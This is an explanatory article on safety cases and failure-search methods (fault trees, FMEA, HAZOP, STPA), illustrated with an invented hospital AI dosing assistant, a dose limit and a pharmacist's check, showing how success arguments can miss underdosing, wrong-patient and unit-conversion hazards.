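# AI safety cases: arguing that a system will work versus searching for the ways it can fail

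## What is a safety case, and what does it mean to argue from success or from failure?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and other dangerous installations write safety cases, usually because a regulator requires them. Since about 2024, AI developers have also taken up the idea.

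A safety case differs from other safety paperwork because it includes an argument that the system is safe. Under older rules, a manufacturer showed that it had met a list of technical requirements, and its product was assumed to be safe as a result. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) describes how British regulators moved from this approach to setting goals that operators must show they have met. Test results alone are not sufficient, because someone still has to explain why they are enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds the presumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

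### Claims, argument and evidence

The top-level claim of a safety case is the statement that the rest of the case is meant to support. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a simple example for an insulin pump: "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". Nearly every word of this claim needs to be defined. A design document specifies the pump, and the user's guide defines routine use. For "adequately safe", Hawkins uses a British legal standard, "as low as reasonably practicable". The standard goes back to a 1949 court case and requires whoever runs a system to keep reducing the risk until the money or effort needed for the next reduction would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

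Sub-claims support the top-level claim. Hawkins has one for each danger on the pump's list: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Each sub-claim splits into smaller ones until evidence, in the form of a test report or an analysis, can support them directly. The argument, in the narrow sense, is the reasoning that joins these levels, for instance that a pump safe against those three dangers is a safe pump. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, stresses that such reasoning is usually inductive, meaning that the premises give strong grounds for the conclusion without proving it. So a reader can accept all the evidence and still reasonably doubt the top-level claim.

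Two notations are commonly used to diagram safety arguments. Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. It puts claims in rectangles, the reasoning between them in parallelograms and references to evidence in circles. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) comes from the British consultancy Adelard. According to Rushby, the two differ mostly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows, though CAE puts more weight on the written justification for each step and GSN more on the overall structure. Neither notation makes an argument any truer, and the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), says this about GSN.

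### Where safety cases come from

After a reactor caught fire at Windscale in 1957, Britain passed the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 and revised it in 1965, creating a licensing scheme that required nuclear operators to produce a safety case. Early safety cases were narratives about the design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, engineers had no good way to fit a computer-based shutdown system into the case for a new type of reactor, so they began to require an explicit argument linking the evidence to the goals. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry brought safety cases to the offshore industry. Britain's railways adopted them in 1994 and its Ministry of Defence in 1996. Makers of health software for the National Health Service in England have had to submit them since 2013 (Sujan and Habli, 2023, *Changing the patient safety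 mindset*). Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the strong interest in safety cases for AI to 2024, the year in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety policies.

### Hazards, failure modes and two ways of arguing

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions are bad enough. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), which teaches a method for finding harmful commands and missing feedback in a system, includes worst-case surroundings in the definition. A pump that delivers too much insulin is therefore in a hazardous state even if the patient has just eaten a large meal and comes to no harm, because the designer can't count on the patient having eaten.

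A failure mode is a narrower idea, a particular way in which a part or step can go wrong. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives the examples of a valve that does not open and a software timeout that runs out too early. It also applies the term to what people do or fail to do. Several failure modes can lead to the same hazard (a jammed valve and a mistyped setting can both result in the wrong dose of insulin). A hazard can also arise when every part does exactly what its designers intended, if they were wrong about what it should do.

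A success argument is an explanation of why a system will stay safe, based on how events are expected to unfold. A failure search is any methodical procedure for listing the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers have several, including the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes, and the premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why.

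A good conventional safety case already rests on a search for failures, so the contrast should not be overstated. Hawkins wants the core argument to show first that the developers have identified all of the hazards, and then that they have dealt with each one. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes the same order for the IT systems that care professionals use. Staff go through a product's functions asking "what if", record the hazards and the measures against them in a log, and then present that analysis more formally as the clinical safety case.

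Arguing from success and arguing from failure differ in emphasis, both in how a team builds the case and in what a reviewer sees. A team can start with the claim it hopes to make and gather support for it, or start with the ways people might get hurt and use that list to decide what it has to claim. A reviewer may get the list of hazards, with the reasons each is under control, or little more than an assurance that such a list exists.

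A small diagram in the GSN standard shows how little of the search for hazards can be visible in a safety case. Its reasoning step reads "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards". An attached oval, marked A for assumption, reads "All credible hazards have been identified". In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support. The diagram would look the same whether the hazards were identified through months of careful analysis or an afternoon of guesswork. It is there to teach the symbol, so it is not evidence of how engineers usually work. Hawkins treats the completeness of the pump's hazard list as a claim that needs its own argument, covering who compiled the list, how they did it and who reviewed it. Hawkins also has users report any new hazard they find once the pump is in service.

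### A dosing assistant on a hospital ward

Take an invented case. On a hospital ward an AI assistant reads each patient's record and drafts the dose of any drug the patient needs. A separate piece of software blocks every dose above a fixed limit for that drug. A pharmacist then checks each order before the drug goes to the patient. A success argument for this arrangement might run:

1. Using the assistant to draft drug doses on this ward is acceptably safe.
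2. On past orders, the assistant's drafts nearly always matched the dose that a senior doctor had chosen.
3. If a draft is above the limit for the drug, the software blocks it.
4. In testing, the software blocked every dose above the limit.
5. A pharmacist checks each order before the drug reaches the patient.
6. A harmful dose would have to get past the limit and then past the pharmacist, which is very unlikely.

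Line 1 is the top-level claim. Lines 3 and 5 are sub-claims, lines 2 and 4 report evidence, and line 6 supplies the reasoning that is supposed to carry the reader from the rest up to line 1. It is a sensible argument, and someone who knew the ward might well sign it. But it passes over at least four ways in which a patient could come to harm:

- **A dose that is too low.** The limit works in one direction only. A patient with a serious infection who gets a third of the antibiotic they need can die of it, and the software has no reason to block anything.
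- **The wrong patient.** The assistant reads the record of the person in the next bed and drafts a dose that would be perfectly right for that person.
- **A unit mix-up below the limit.** A nurse types a child's weight in pounds into a box meant for kilograms. The child weighs 20 kilograms, or 44 pounds, and the drug calls for 10 milligrams per kilogram. The right dose is 200 milligrams, the draft comes out at 440, and the limit is 500.
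- **A pharmacist who comes to trust the assistant.** After months of correct drafts the pharmacist still opens every order and still clicks to approve it, but no longer works out the dose independently.

None of these makes any of lines 2 to 5 false. The drafts nearly always match the doctors' choices, the software blocks what it should, and the pharmacist who has stopped calculating does, in a sense, check each order. The error is in line 6, which uses "harmful" as if it meant "above the limit". The limit doesn't stop an underdose, another patient's dose or a child's dose that has more than doubled, so the pharmacist is the only check left in those cases. If the pharmacist has also come to rely on the assistant, there may be no working check at all.

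Under these definitions, "the patient gets less of the drug than they need" is a hazard. Reading pounds as kilograms is a failure mode, and so is the pharmacist's lapse of attention. The blocking software works as designed in all four cases, so testing it harder would find nothing.

A writer who had thought of underdosing could easily have added a lower limit, and a line about it, to the success argument. But the six lines above look complete without one, so a writer might not notice that it is missing. The insulin pump's list of hazards puts blood sugar that is too low right beside blood sugar that is too high, so the omission of either would be obvious.

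### What would count as catching an overlooked failure

Accident records don't settle much about which approach works better. Rushby reports that reportable accidents in Britain's offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change to safety cases, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of that drop the safety cases caused. For the chemical industry, Sujan and colleagues cite a review that found no direct evidence that the regulations requiring safety cases had reduced the risk of accidents. They also point out that aircraft have extremely low accident rates, though their makers don't have to produce safety cases for certification. In their account, industries adopted safety cases because spelling out the reasoning seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit. They call for controlled experiments, among other kinds of study. Knowing whether safety cases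 work still wouldn't tell us which way of writing them finds more problems.

A narrower test would compare how many overlooked failures people catch using each of two formats. Someone catches an overlooked failure when they name, before the system goes into use, a specific way it could cause harm that the people responsible for it had not dealt with. An experimenter would give similar people the same system, information and amount of time, change only the format, and count what they find. The experimenter would check these findings against a separate list of failures, which could come from planted flaws, records of past accidents, or the pooled findings of several independent teams. The experimenter would also need to count false alarms, since a format that leads people to write down two hundred trivial worries may make the four important ones easy to miss.

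A format needs separate tests on writers and readers, because it might help the team that builds the system think of underdosing without helping a reviewer who sees only the finished document, or the reverse.

In Hawkins's infusion pump example, the original list had three hazards. A deliberate search for objections to the safety case then found a fourth, an allergic reaction to the pump's materials, which was added to both the list and the argument. This is weak evidence for the method, since Hawkins constructed the example to illustrate it. The knowledge of the allergy hazard also came from earlier use of infusion pumps, so a team without that experience might have searched just as hard and missed it.

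The scoring has to be strict about detail. A reviewer of the ward's safety case has caught one of the four if they write that a weight in pounds, read as kilograms, can double a child's dose without reaching the limit. Writing "there may be medication errors" doesn't count, because nobody could act on it.

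## Are arguing for success and listing failures logically the same?

In a complete model of a system, an argument for success and a list of failures contain the same information, and a mechanical rule turns either one into the other. Real models are incomplete, though, so it matters what people left out. Fault trees are a good example because their logic is simple enough to check by hand.

### Building a fault tree

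A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back, through AND and OR gates, to the combinations of causes that produce it. Andrews and Lunt, in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, trace the idea to the early 1960s, when an engineer named Watson at Bell Telephone Laboratories was working on the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile.

The unwanted event goes at the top of the diagram, so engineers call it the top event. The analyst lists its immediate causes, then the immediate causes of each of those. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a guide for NASA, gives the example of a tap that runs dry. Either something is blocking the tap or no water is reaching it. Only the second has causes further back along the pipe, such as the water company cutting off the supply. An analyst who jumps straight to the water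 company may miss a faulty valve in between. The branches end in basic events, which are causes the analyst doesn't break down any further.

Gates join the levels. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough to produce the one above. Under an AND gate, all of them have to happen. One of the NASA guide's small examples has two pumps, side by side, pushing water through a single valve to a set of nozzles:

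- No water reaches the nozzles (OR)
  - The valve is stuck closed
  - No water reaches the valve (AND)
    - Pump 1 fails
    - Pump 2 fails

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that causes the top event. This tree has two: the stuck valve on its own, and the failure of both pumps together. Cut sets with a single event deserve attention first, because that event alone is enough to cause the accident. The cut sets here are easy to see from the pipes, but a large tree can have 100,000, and software has to find them. Andrews and Lunt point out that two engineers will probably draw different trees for the same system. The trees will still have the same minimal cut sets if their logic is the same.

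### Turning it into a success tree

De Morgan's laws are two rules for denying a compound statement. "Not (A or B)" means the same as "not A and not B", and "not (A and B)" means the same as "not A or not B". Applying them to a fault tree means replacing every event with its opposite, every OR with AND, and every AND with OR. The result is a success tree, which shows what has to go right to prevent the top event.

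In the usual engineering notation, + stands for OR, · for AND, and a prime mark for "does not happen". If T is the top event, V the stuck valve, and A and B the two pump failures, then:

T = V + A·B

T′ = V′·(A′ + B′) = V′·A′ + V′·B′

So water reaches the nozzles if the valve is open and pump 1 is running, or if the valve is open and pump 2 is running. These are the minimal path sets, the smallest combinations that guarantee success. Applying the same rule again gives back the original fault tree, so no information is lost.

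The prose safety argument for the hospital's dosing assistant works the same way. Its claim is, in effect, that an order is safe if the draft is right, the limit blocks a wrong draft, or the pharmacist catches it. Equivalently, an order is harmful only if the draft is wrong, the limit lets it through, and the pharmacist misses it. The six-line success argument therefore contains a small fault tree, with one cut set of three events.

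### The case for working in "failure space"

Engineers mostly draw the tree of failures anyway. In the *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues accept that the two approaches are equivalent but still recommend working in "failure space", which means analysing how a system can fail. Stamatelatos and colleagues repeat the handbook's reasons almost word for word.

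People agree more easily on what counts as failure than on what counts as success. Buyers of an aircraft may want it to fly high, fly fast, carry a heavy load and go a long way without refuelling. The finished aircraft will be a compromise, and they can argue for years about whether it is a success, but they will agree that a crash is a failure. This is a good reason to start from specific harms. It isn't really a reason to prefer fault trees to success trees, because "success" in a success tree only means that the fault tree's top event, such as a crash, doesn't happen, and people who agree on what a crash is will agree on that too. The point applies better to a safety case whose top-level claim is that the system is "adequately safe", with the meaning left to the reader.

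Vesely and colleagues also say that, in practice, there are usually fewer ways to fail than to succeed. They report that analysts covered the whole Minuteman system with three fault trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a "fault launch". They say that describing success might take several hundred models. Some of that difference arises because success can mean many things, but the counts can differ even when the definition is fixed. Silva, Gomes and colleagues (2015), in *An Effective Algorithm for Computing All-terminal Reliability Bounds*, give formulas for a communication network in which every point must be able to reach every other. For ten points with a direct link between each pair, the formulas give 511 minimal cut sets and 100 million minimal path sets.

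As a rule of thumb, a system has fewer minimal ways to fail than to succeed, but heavy redundancy can reverse this. Suppose that ten separate water lines each need one pump and one valve, and that any one line can supply all the water needed. There are ten minimal ways to succeed, one for each line. The system fails only if every line loses its pump or its valve, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal ways to fail.

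The last reason to work from failures is that the arithmetic is easier. Vesely and colleagues analyze a system of two valves that operate side by side in two phases. In each phase, at least one valve must open, and both must close at the end. Each valve has a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing to close in each phase. Two valves and two phases give four chances for this to happen, so the probability of system failure is about 8 in 10,000, ignoring the much rarer cases where several things go wrong at once. To get the same answer from the success side, they have to find three paths, multiply up to eight probabilities along each, and add the results to get a success probability of 0.99919997. Computers have made this advantage less important than it was in 1981.

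All three reasons are about what is convenient for an analyst who already knows the possible events. They don't show that people who start from failure think of more failures. Psychologists' experiments on whether people notice missing branches in a fault tree provide a different kind of evidence.

### The hospital example in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ward's assistant gets 1 order in 100 wrong, the limit lets 1 in 10 of those errors through, and the pharmacist misses 1 in 20 of the errors that remain. Out of 100,000 orders, the assistant gets 1,000 wrong. The limit stops 900 of these and the pharmacist catches 95 of the other 100, so 5 harmful orders reach patients.

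Counting the successes gives the same result. The assistant gets 99,000 orders right, the limit blocks 900 and the pharmacist catches 95, for a total of 99,995 safe outcomes.

Now suppose that a fifth of the wrong drafts are doses that are too low. The limit works only on high doses, so all 200 of these get past it, along with 80 of the 800 other errors. The pharmacist now has 280 errors to catch and misses 14. If the pharmacist has also come to trust the assistant and misses half of the 280 errors, 140 harmful orders get through.

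| Invented assumptions | Wrong drafts per 100,000 orders | Get past the limit | Reach the patient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every error is of a kind the limit can catch; the pharmacist misses 1 in 20 | 1,000 | 100 | 5 |
| A fifth of the errors are doses that are too low | 1,000 | 280 | 14 |
| The pharmacist also comes to miss half | 1,000 | 280 | 140 |

The last figure is 28 times the first, even though the assistant makes the same number of mistakes and the software still blocks every dose above the limit.

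### What happens when something is missing

Leaving out a safeguard makes a system look worse than it is. If the ward's success argument had left out the pharmacist, the first calculation would have given 100 harmful orders instead of 5. Overlooking a way to fail makes the system look safer, whether the analyst draws a fault tree or writes a success argument. Someone who never thinks of low doses will report 5 harmful orders when the true number is 14.

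Beichelt and Spross (1989) prove a similar mathematical result in *Bounds on the reliability of binary coherent systems*. Using only some of a system's path sets gives a lower bound on its reliability, and using only some of its cut sets gives an upper bound. "Coherent" means, roughly, that every part matters and that repairing a part never makes the system worse. Silva and colleagues build up both bounds for networks one term at a time. Each extra path set can only raise the lower bound, and each extra cut set can only lower the upper bound.

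An incomplete list of successes underestimates the chance that the system works, which is safer than the overestimate an incomplete list of failures gives. But this lower bound holds only if every path on the list guarantees success, and that is hard to know. In the pumping example, the diagram includes a water source, but the fault tree has no event for the source running dry. The success tree has the same gap, so it counts an open valve and a running pump as enough to get water to the nozzles, even if the source is empty.

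A cut set is easier to check than a set of conditions that is supposed to guarantee success. You can confirm that a stuck valve stops the water by following one sequence of events, but to confirm that an open valve and a running pump guarantee water, you need a complete list of everything that could stop it. So a success argument can depend on a failure search that isn't shown to the reader.

The same thing happens on the ward once someone adds low doses to the tree. There are now two cut sets. One is the old combination of three events, with the wrong draft now specifically too high. The other has only two: the assistant drafts a dose that is too low, and the pharmacist misses it. Applying De Morgan's laws gives three path sets:

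- The pharmacist catches every wrong draft.
- The assistant drafts no wrong doses, high or low.
- The limit blocks every dose that is too high, *and* the assistant drafts none that are too low.

In the original argument, a working limit was enough on its own, but now it is enough only with a condition that nobody had written down.

Fault trees also have gaps of this kind, some of them deliberate. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that a tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic. Their ground rules, which they tell readers to check against each problem, leave out most wiring and piping faults because these are rare. The rules also leave out "errors of commission", in which a person does something unforeseen, because there are almost endless things a person might do. A nurse who types a weight in pounds into a box meant for kilograms could well be making such an error. Andrews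 and Lunt say that no set of rules can guarantee that a fault tree has the right logic.

### When safeguards fail together

The ward calculation also multiplies the safeguards' failure rates. The exact rule for an AND gate with two events is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has happened)

The analyst can replace the last term with P(B) only if the events are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the probability of the other. If B always happens when A does, the second safeguard adds nothing and the answer is P(A).

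Suppose, in the first row of the table, that the pharmacist would miss 50 of the 1,000 errors if the limit filtered out none of them. Multiplying the failure rates assumes that those 50 are spread evenly, so that 5 of them are among the 100 errors the limit lets through. But the limit and the pharmacist may both tend to catch the glaring overdoses and miss the subtle ones. In the worst case, all 50 are among the 100, and 50 harmful orders reach patients instead of 5, even though each safeguard's overall failure rate is unchanged.

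A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several safeguards at once. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a system that fails only if all three of its identical components fail, each of which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 1 in a billion. But if 1% of the failures have a cause that all three components share, such as a manufacturing flaw that inspectors missed, the chance of losing all three this way is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 100, or 1 in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the figure for independent failures, and adding a fourth identical component would barely reduce it. The shared causes they list include check valves that workers installed backwards and nobody tested afterwards.

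On the ward, a child's weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms could be a shared cause of failure. A careful pharmacist who recalculates the dose from the same record gets the same wrong answer as the assistant. The recalculation can catch errors in the assistant's arithmetic but not in the weight. Researchers have raised a similar worry about AI developers who rely on several safety techniques at once.

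Success-based diagrams have the same weakness. *Dependability Modeling* (Tröger, 2013), a set of lecture slides on both fault trees and their success-based equivalent, gives independence between failures as a general rule for such models. The last line of the ward's success argument makes the same assumption in words when it describes a miss by both safeguards as "very unlikely".

Analysts can add a shared cause to the fault tree as its own event, joined by an OR gate to the case where the safeguards fail separately. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend this for any set of identical backup parts that move or switch, such as pumps and valves, and whenever the analyst is in doubt. They also suggest checking the final probability. They call a result of 1 in a billion or lower "fictitious" and say it generally means the analyst has missed more likely ways for the top event to happen.

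## How do the methods that search for failures work?

A fault tree works back from an accident that the analyst has already thought of. An analyst who draws one for "the patient gets too much of the drug" may never draw another for "the patient gets too little". Engineers use other methods to come up with the list of accidents and causes: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) and the premortem. Each gives people a different prompt, so a team that tried all four on the hospital ward would produce four rather different lists.

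The ward examples below use the same AI assistant, dose limit and pharmacist's check as before, and the scores in them are invented.

### FMEA: going through the steps one by one

An FMEA is a long table. The team divides a machine into parts, or a process into steps, and writes down every way it can think of that each one could go wrong. Each failure mode gets its own row, where the team also records what would happen as a result. Hospitals usually pick a high-risk process. In the steps set out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, people from several professions draw a flowchart of the process, identify the failures along with their causes and effects, and give each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10:

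- **Severity:** how badly the failure could hurt someone.
- **Occurrence:** how likely it is to happen.
- **Detection:** how hard it would be to catch in time, with 10 for a failure that people would almost never catch.

Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number, which can be anything from 1 to 1,000. The team normally deals with the highest numbers first and works down until it runs out of time or money. Part of the ward's worksheet might look like this:

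| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A nurse enters the child's weight | The nurse types pounds into the kilograms box | The child gets more than double the right dose | 8 | 4 | 7 | 224 |
| The assistant reads the record | It opens the record of the patient in the next bed | The patient gets someone else's dose | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |
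| The software compares the dose with the limit | The software is down and every order goes through | Only the pharmacist can stop an overdose | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| The pharmacist checks the order | The pharmacist approves it without working out the dose | Only the limit can stop an overdose | 5 | 4 | 6 | 120 |

An FMEA can catch a mix-up between pounds and kilograms largely because of its flowchart. The ward's success argument had no line about anyone typing in a weight, so a reader had no particular reason to think about units. The flowchart includes typing in the weight as a step, so the team has to fill in a row for it.

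The search ends when every step has its rows. It is clear when every step has been covered, but not when every failure mode has, because someone could always think of another way for a nurse to mistype a number.

An FMEA is much better at finding single failures than combinations of them, as the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) point out in comparing the two methods. For example, the last two rows of the worksheet each get a severity of only 5 because the other safeguard is still there. If the limit software goes down for an update at night, when one tired pharmacist is covering three wards, neither safeguard is there, and the worksheet has no row for that. Adding such rows soon becomes impractical. A worksheet with 50 failure modes would need 1,225 more rows to cover every pair, and 19,600 more to cover every group of three.

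The guidelines also say that an FMEA doesn't usually consider human operators specifically, since it examines pieces of equipment. This is less of a problem in a hospital, where people do most of the steps.

### The trouble with multiplying the scores

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005) describes the risk priority number as easy to use but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". The basic problem is that the scores are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, and multiplication only makes sense if it is. For example, if each step up the occurrence scale means a failure is ten times as common, a failure that moves from 2 to 4 becomes a hundred times as common, but its risk priority number only doubles.

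Very different failures can also get the same score. A rare mistake that kills the patient might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, and a smudged label that annoys the nurses every day might score 2 × 10 × 3 = 60.

The scale has large gaps, too. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible, and the highest are 1,000, 900, 810 and 800. A drop from 1,000 to 900 might look like a big improvement, but it only means that one of the three scores went from 10 to 9.

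Small disagreements over scores can matter more than they should. Raising the detection score by one adds 90 to the product if severity is 10 and occurrence is 9, but only 4 if both are 2. On the ward's worksheet, the pharmacist approving without calculating ranks second with 120. If the team had scored that failure 5 for detection instead of 6, the product would be 100, and the mix-up between patients would rank above it.

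Some engineers no longer multiply the three scores. According to the podcast *Quality during Design*, the car industry's latest standard has users look up a priority in a table based on those scores instead. This lets the table's designers give deadly failures a high priority even when they are rare. People still have to choose the scores, and neither the multiplication nor the table affects whether the worksheet lists the right failures.

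### HAZOP: a meeting with guide words

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry and other industries that process fluids. Five to eight people meet with a detailed diagram of the plant. For a new chemical plant, the New South Wales guidelines suggest a project design engineer, a process engineer, an electrical engineer, an instrument engineer and the manager who will run the plant. Someone independent who knows the method well chairs the meeting. At least one person needs the authority to agree to expensive changes.

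The team compares what each part of the plant should do, which engineers call the design intent, with a list of guide words. The IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), an international standard for the method, gives seven basic ones: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. It adds early, late, before and after for anything where timing matters. The meeting goes roughly like this:

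1. The designer explains what one pipe is for and how it should normally run.
2. The chair combines a guide word with something about the pipe, for example "more flow".
3. The team discusses whether more flow is possible, what could cause it, whether it would be dangerous and whether the operator would notice.
4. If the existing safeguards are good enough, the team moves on. If not, someone writes down the problem and the name of the person who will deal with it.
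5. After the last guide word, the chair colours in the pipe on the diagram and picks the next one.

Once the team has coloured in every pipe in a section of the drawing, it reviews that section as a whole, using extra guide words for events such as start-up, emergency shutdown and power cuts.

A HAZOP meeting is for finding problems. The New South Wales Department of Planning tells teams to put off any they can't solve quickly, and the UK Ministry of Defence says one aim of a HAZOP is to work out what information will be needed to decide what to do about them. The work gets tedious, so the department recommends sessions of no more than half a day when a study will last several days. It also wants a record of the safeguards that the team found adequate, because otherwise someone may remove one years later without knowing what it was for.

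A part doesn't have to be a pipe. The IEC also allows a step in a procedure, a signal or even a clause in a contract. On the ward, one step is "the assistant sends the pharmacist the right dose for this patient, in time for the next round". The guide words might produce:

| Guide word | What could happen |
|---|---|
| No | The assistant sends nothing, and the patient misses a dose |
| More | The dose is too high |
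| Less | The dose is too low |
| As well as | The assistant drafts a new painkiller while a similar one is still on the chart, and the patient gets both |
| Part of | The patient needs two antibiotics, and the draft includes only one |
| Reverse | A blood test calls for a lower dose, and the assistant raises it |
| Other than | The dose is for a different patient |
| Late | The draft arrives hours after the patient needed the drug |
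| Before | The assistant drafts the dose before the latest kidney test comes back |

The low dose that the ward's success argument overlooked comes up in the third row because "less" is on the list whether or not anyone is worried about low doses. The problem with the two painkillers is new. Each dose is below its own drug's limit, so the software blocks neither, even though the combination could be dangerous.

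HAZOP has the clearest stopping rule of the four methods: the team is done when it has used every relevant guide word on every part. The New South Wales guidelines claim that the guide words cover "every conceivable way" of departing from the design. The IEC is more careful, saying that a search is comprehensive only if the description covers everything the design should do and the guide words cover every possible departure from it. To save time, the study leader usually chooses the combinations of parts and guide words before the meeting, and a poor choice can leave a gap. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, warns that HAZOP's orderly structure can give people a false sense of security.

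Because the team looks for departures from the design intent, it can easily miss a mistake in the intent itself. Suppose the assistant is meant to follow the hospital's dosing guideline, and the guideline is out of date. The assistant sends the dose the guideline specifies, on time and for the right patient, so none of the guide words applies. The IEC puts checking the design intent outside the scope of a HAZOP, though the leader should make sure the intent is accurate before going ahead.

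Working through a plant one section at a time can also miss accidents that need something to go slightly wrong in three different sections. As Primatech describes the method, the team looks for the causes of each deviation within the section it is discussing. Computer controls make this problem worse, because a single failed circuit card can cut off several controls at once. The New South Wales guidelines suggest a separate HAZOP for complex computer systems. They also describe a version with a third round on human factors, which has its own guide words.

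### STPA: accidents in which nothing breaks

The Mars Polar Lander had software to shut off its engines as soon as its legs touched the ground. Unfolding the legs made the sensors on them give false signals. Engineers expected this but didn't include it in the software's requirements. The software took the signals for a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had behaved as expected and the software had met its requirements, so an engineer looking for broken parts wouldn't have found one. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses this and several aircraft accidents to argue that a system can fail even when no part of it does.

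They also give a less tragic example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars on a moving ferry do exactly that, so the devices worked as designed and disabled the rental cars. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

STPA is a four-step method for analysing how people and machines control a system and what information they rely on to do it. A controller is whoever or whatever gives the commands. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), a controller can be a person, a team, a computer program or an AI agent.

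**1. Choose the losses and hazards.** A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death or a leak of private records. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to each loss. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten, because a longer list makes it harder to see what is missing. The hazards shouldn't mention particular parts of the system, since that would steer people towards some causes and away from others. They also shouldn't contain the word "unsafe", because the list is meant to define it. Reversing each hazard gives a rule that the system must follow, so "aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart".

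**2. Analysts map who controls what.** Commands go down the page, such as from a pilot to the autopilot and from the autopilot to the brakes, and information comes back up. Each controller also has a model of the situation, which may be wrong. Drawing the map can immediately reveal problems, such as a person who has to make a decision but never gets the information needed for it.

**3. Find the commands that could do harm.** For each command on the map, the analyst considers four possibilities:

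- The controller doesn't give the command when it is needed.
- The controller gives the command when it is harmful.
- The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command lasts too long or stops too soon.

The analyst must also write down the circumstances that make an action dangerous. For example, the analyst would write "the autopilot applies the brakes during takeoff", because applying the brakes isn't dangerous by itself.

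**4. Work out how it could happen.** The analysts write explanations called loss scenarios. Some explain why a controller would give a harmful command, perhaps because a sensor reading was late or misleading. Others explain why a good command might have no effect, as when a plane brakes on a wet runway but its wheels slide over the water.

One loss scenario from the handbook involves an aircraft's automatic brakes. During a skid, a system that prevents the wheels from locking can make the measured wheel speed drop to zero for a moment. The readings are accurate, but if the brake computer treats them as a sign that the plane has stopped, it won't brake, and the plane will keep rolling down the runway.

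On the ward, suppose the pharmacist can also put a drug on hold while waiting for a test result. That is a safety measure, so a success argument would probably list it as another reason for confidence. In STPA it is a command like any other:

| Type of unsafe command | On the ward |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The patient's kidneys are failing, and the pharmacist doesn't put the drug on hold |
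| Given when harmful | The pharmacist puts an epilepsy drug on hold, and the patient has a seizure |
| Wrong time or order | The pharmacist puts the drug on hold after the nurse has given the morning dose |
| Wrong duration | The hold stays in place for days after the patient could have safely restarted the drug |

To explain the last one, the analyst looks at who gets which information. Suppose the laboratory sends the new test result to the doctor but not to the pharmacist, who is waiting for it before lifting the hold. The doctor sees that the result is good but the drug is still on hold, and assumes the pharmacist has another reason for the hold. The patient goes without treatment, even though the laboratory, the doctor, the pharmacist and the software have all followed the hospital's procedures. Leveson and Thomas warn about this kind of arrangement, in which two controllers act on the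 same process and each makes assumptions about what the other is doing.

The map also suggests why a pharmacist might come to trust the assistant too much. If nobody tells the pharmacist when an approved dose turns out to be wrong, every approval will seem correct. An analyst can add the hospital's managers to the map, since they decide how many orders a pharmacist has to check in an hour. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), a paper on applying these ideas to the process industry, argues that managerial and organisational causes are becoming more important in accidents.

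Methods other than STPA can also find accidents in which nothing breaks. The FMEA worksheet, for example, included the nurse's mix-up of pounds and kilograms. But an FMEA requires the team to think of a mistake at a particular step, and in the case of the drug on hold nobody makes an obvious one. STPA is more likely to reveal that problem because the team considers how long each command lasts and who hears about it.

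Leveson and Thomas also don't let the analyst cross out a harmful command because a safeguard might stop it. "The assistant drafts double the right dose" stays on the list even though the limit or the pharmacist could catch it, because the safeguard may fail and they want designers to prevent the bad draft anyway. This avoids the problem with the FMEA worksheet, where each safeguard's failure looked fairly harmless because the other one was still working.

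In principle, the search is over when the analyst has considered every command in all four ways and explained how each harmful one could come about. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are "provably complete", meaning that there is no fifth, but the analyst still has to think of the circumstances that belong under each type. Nothing guarantees that "the patient has epilepsy" will occur to anyone. There is also no natural limit to the number of loss scenarios.

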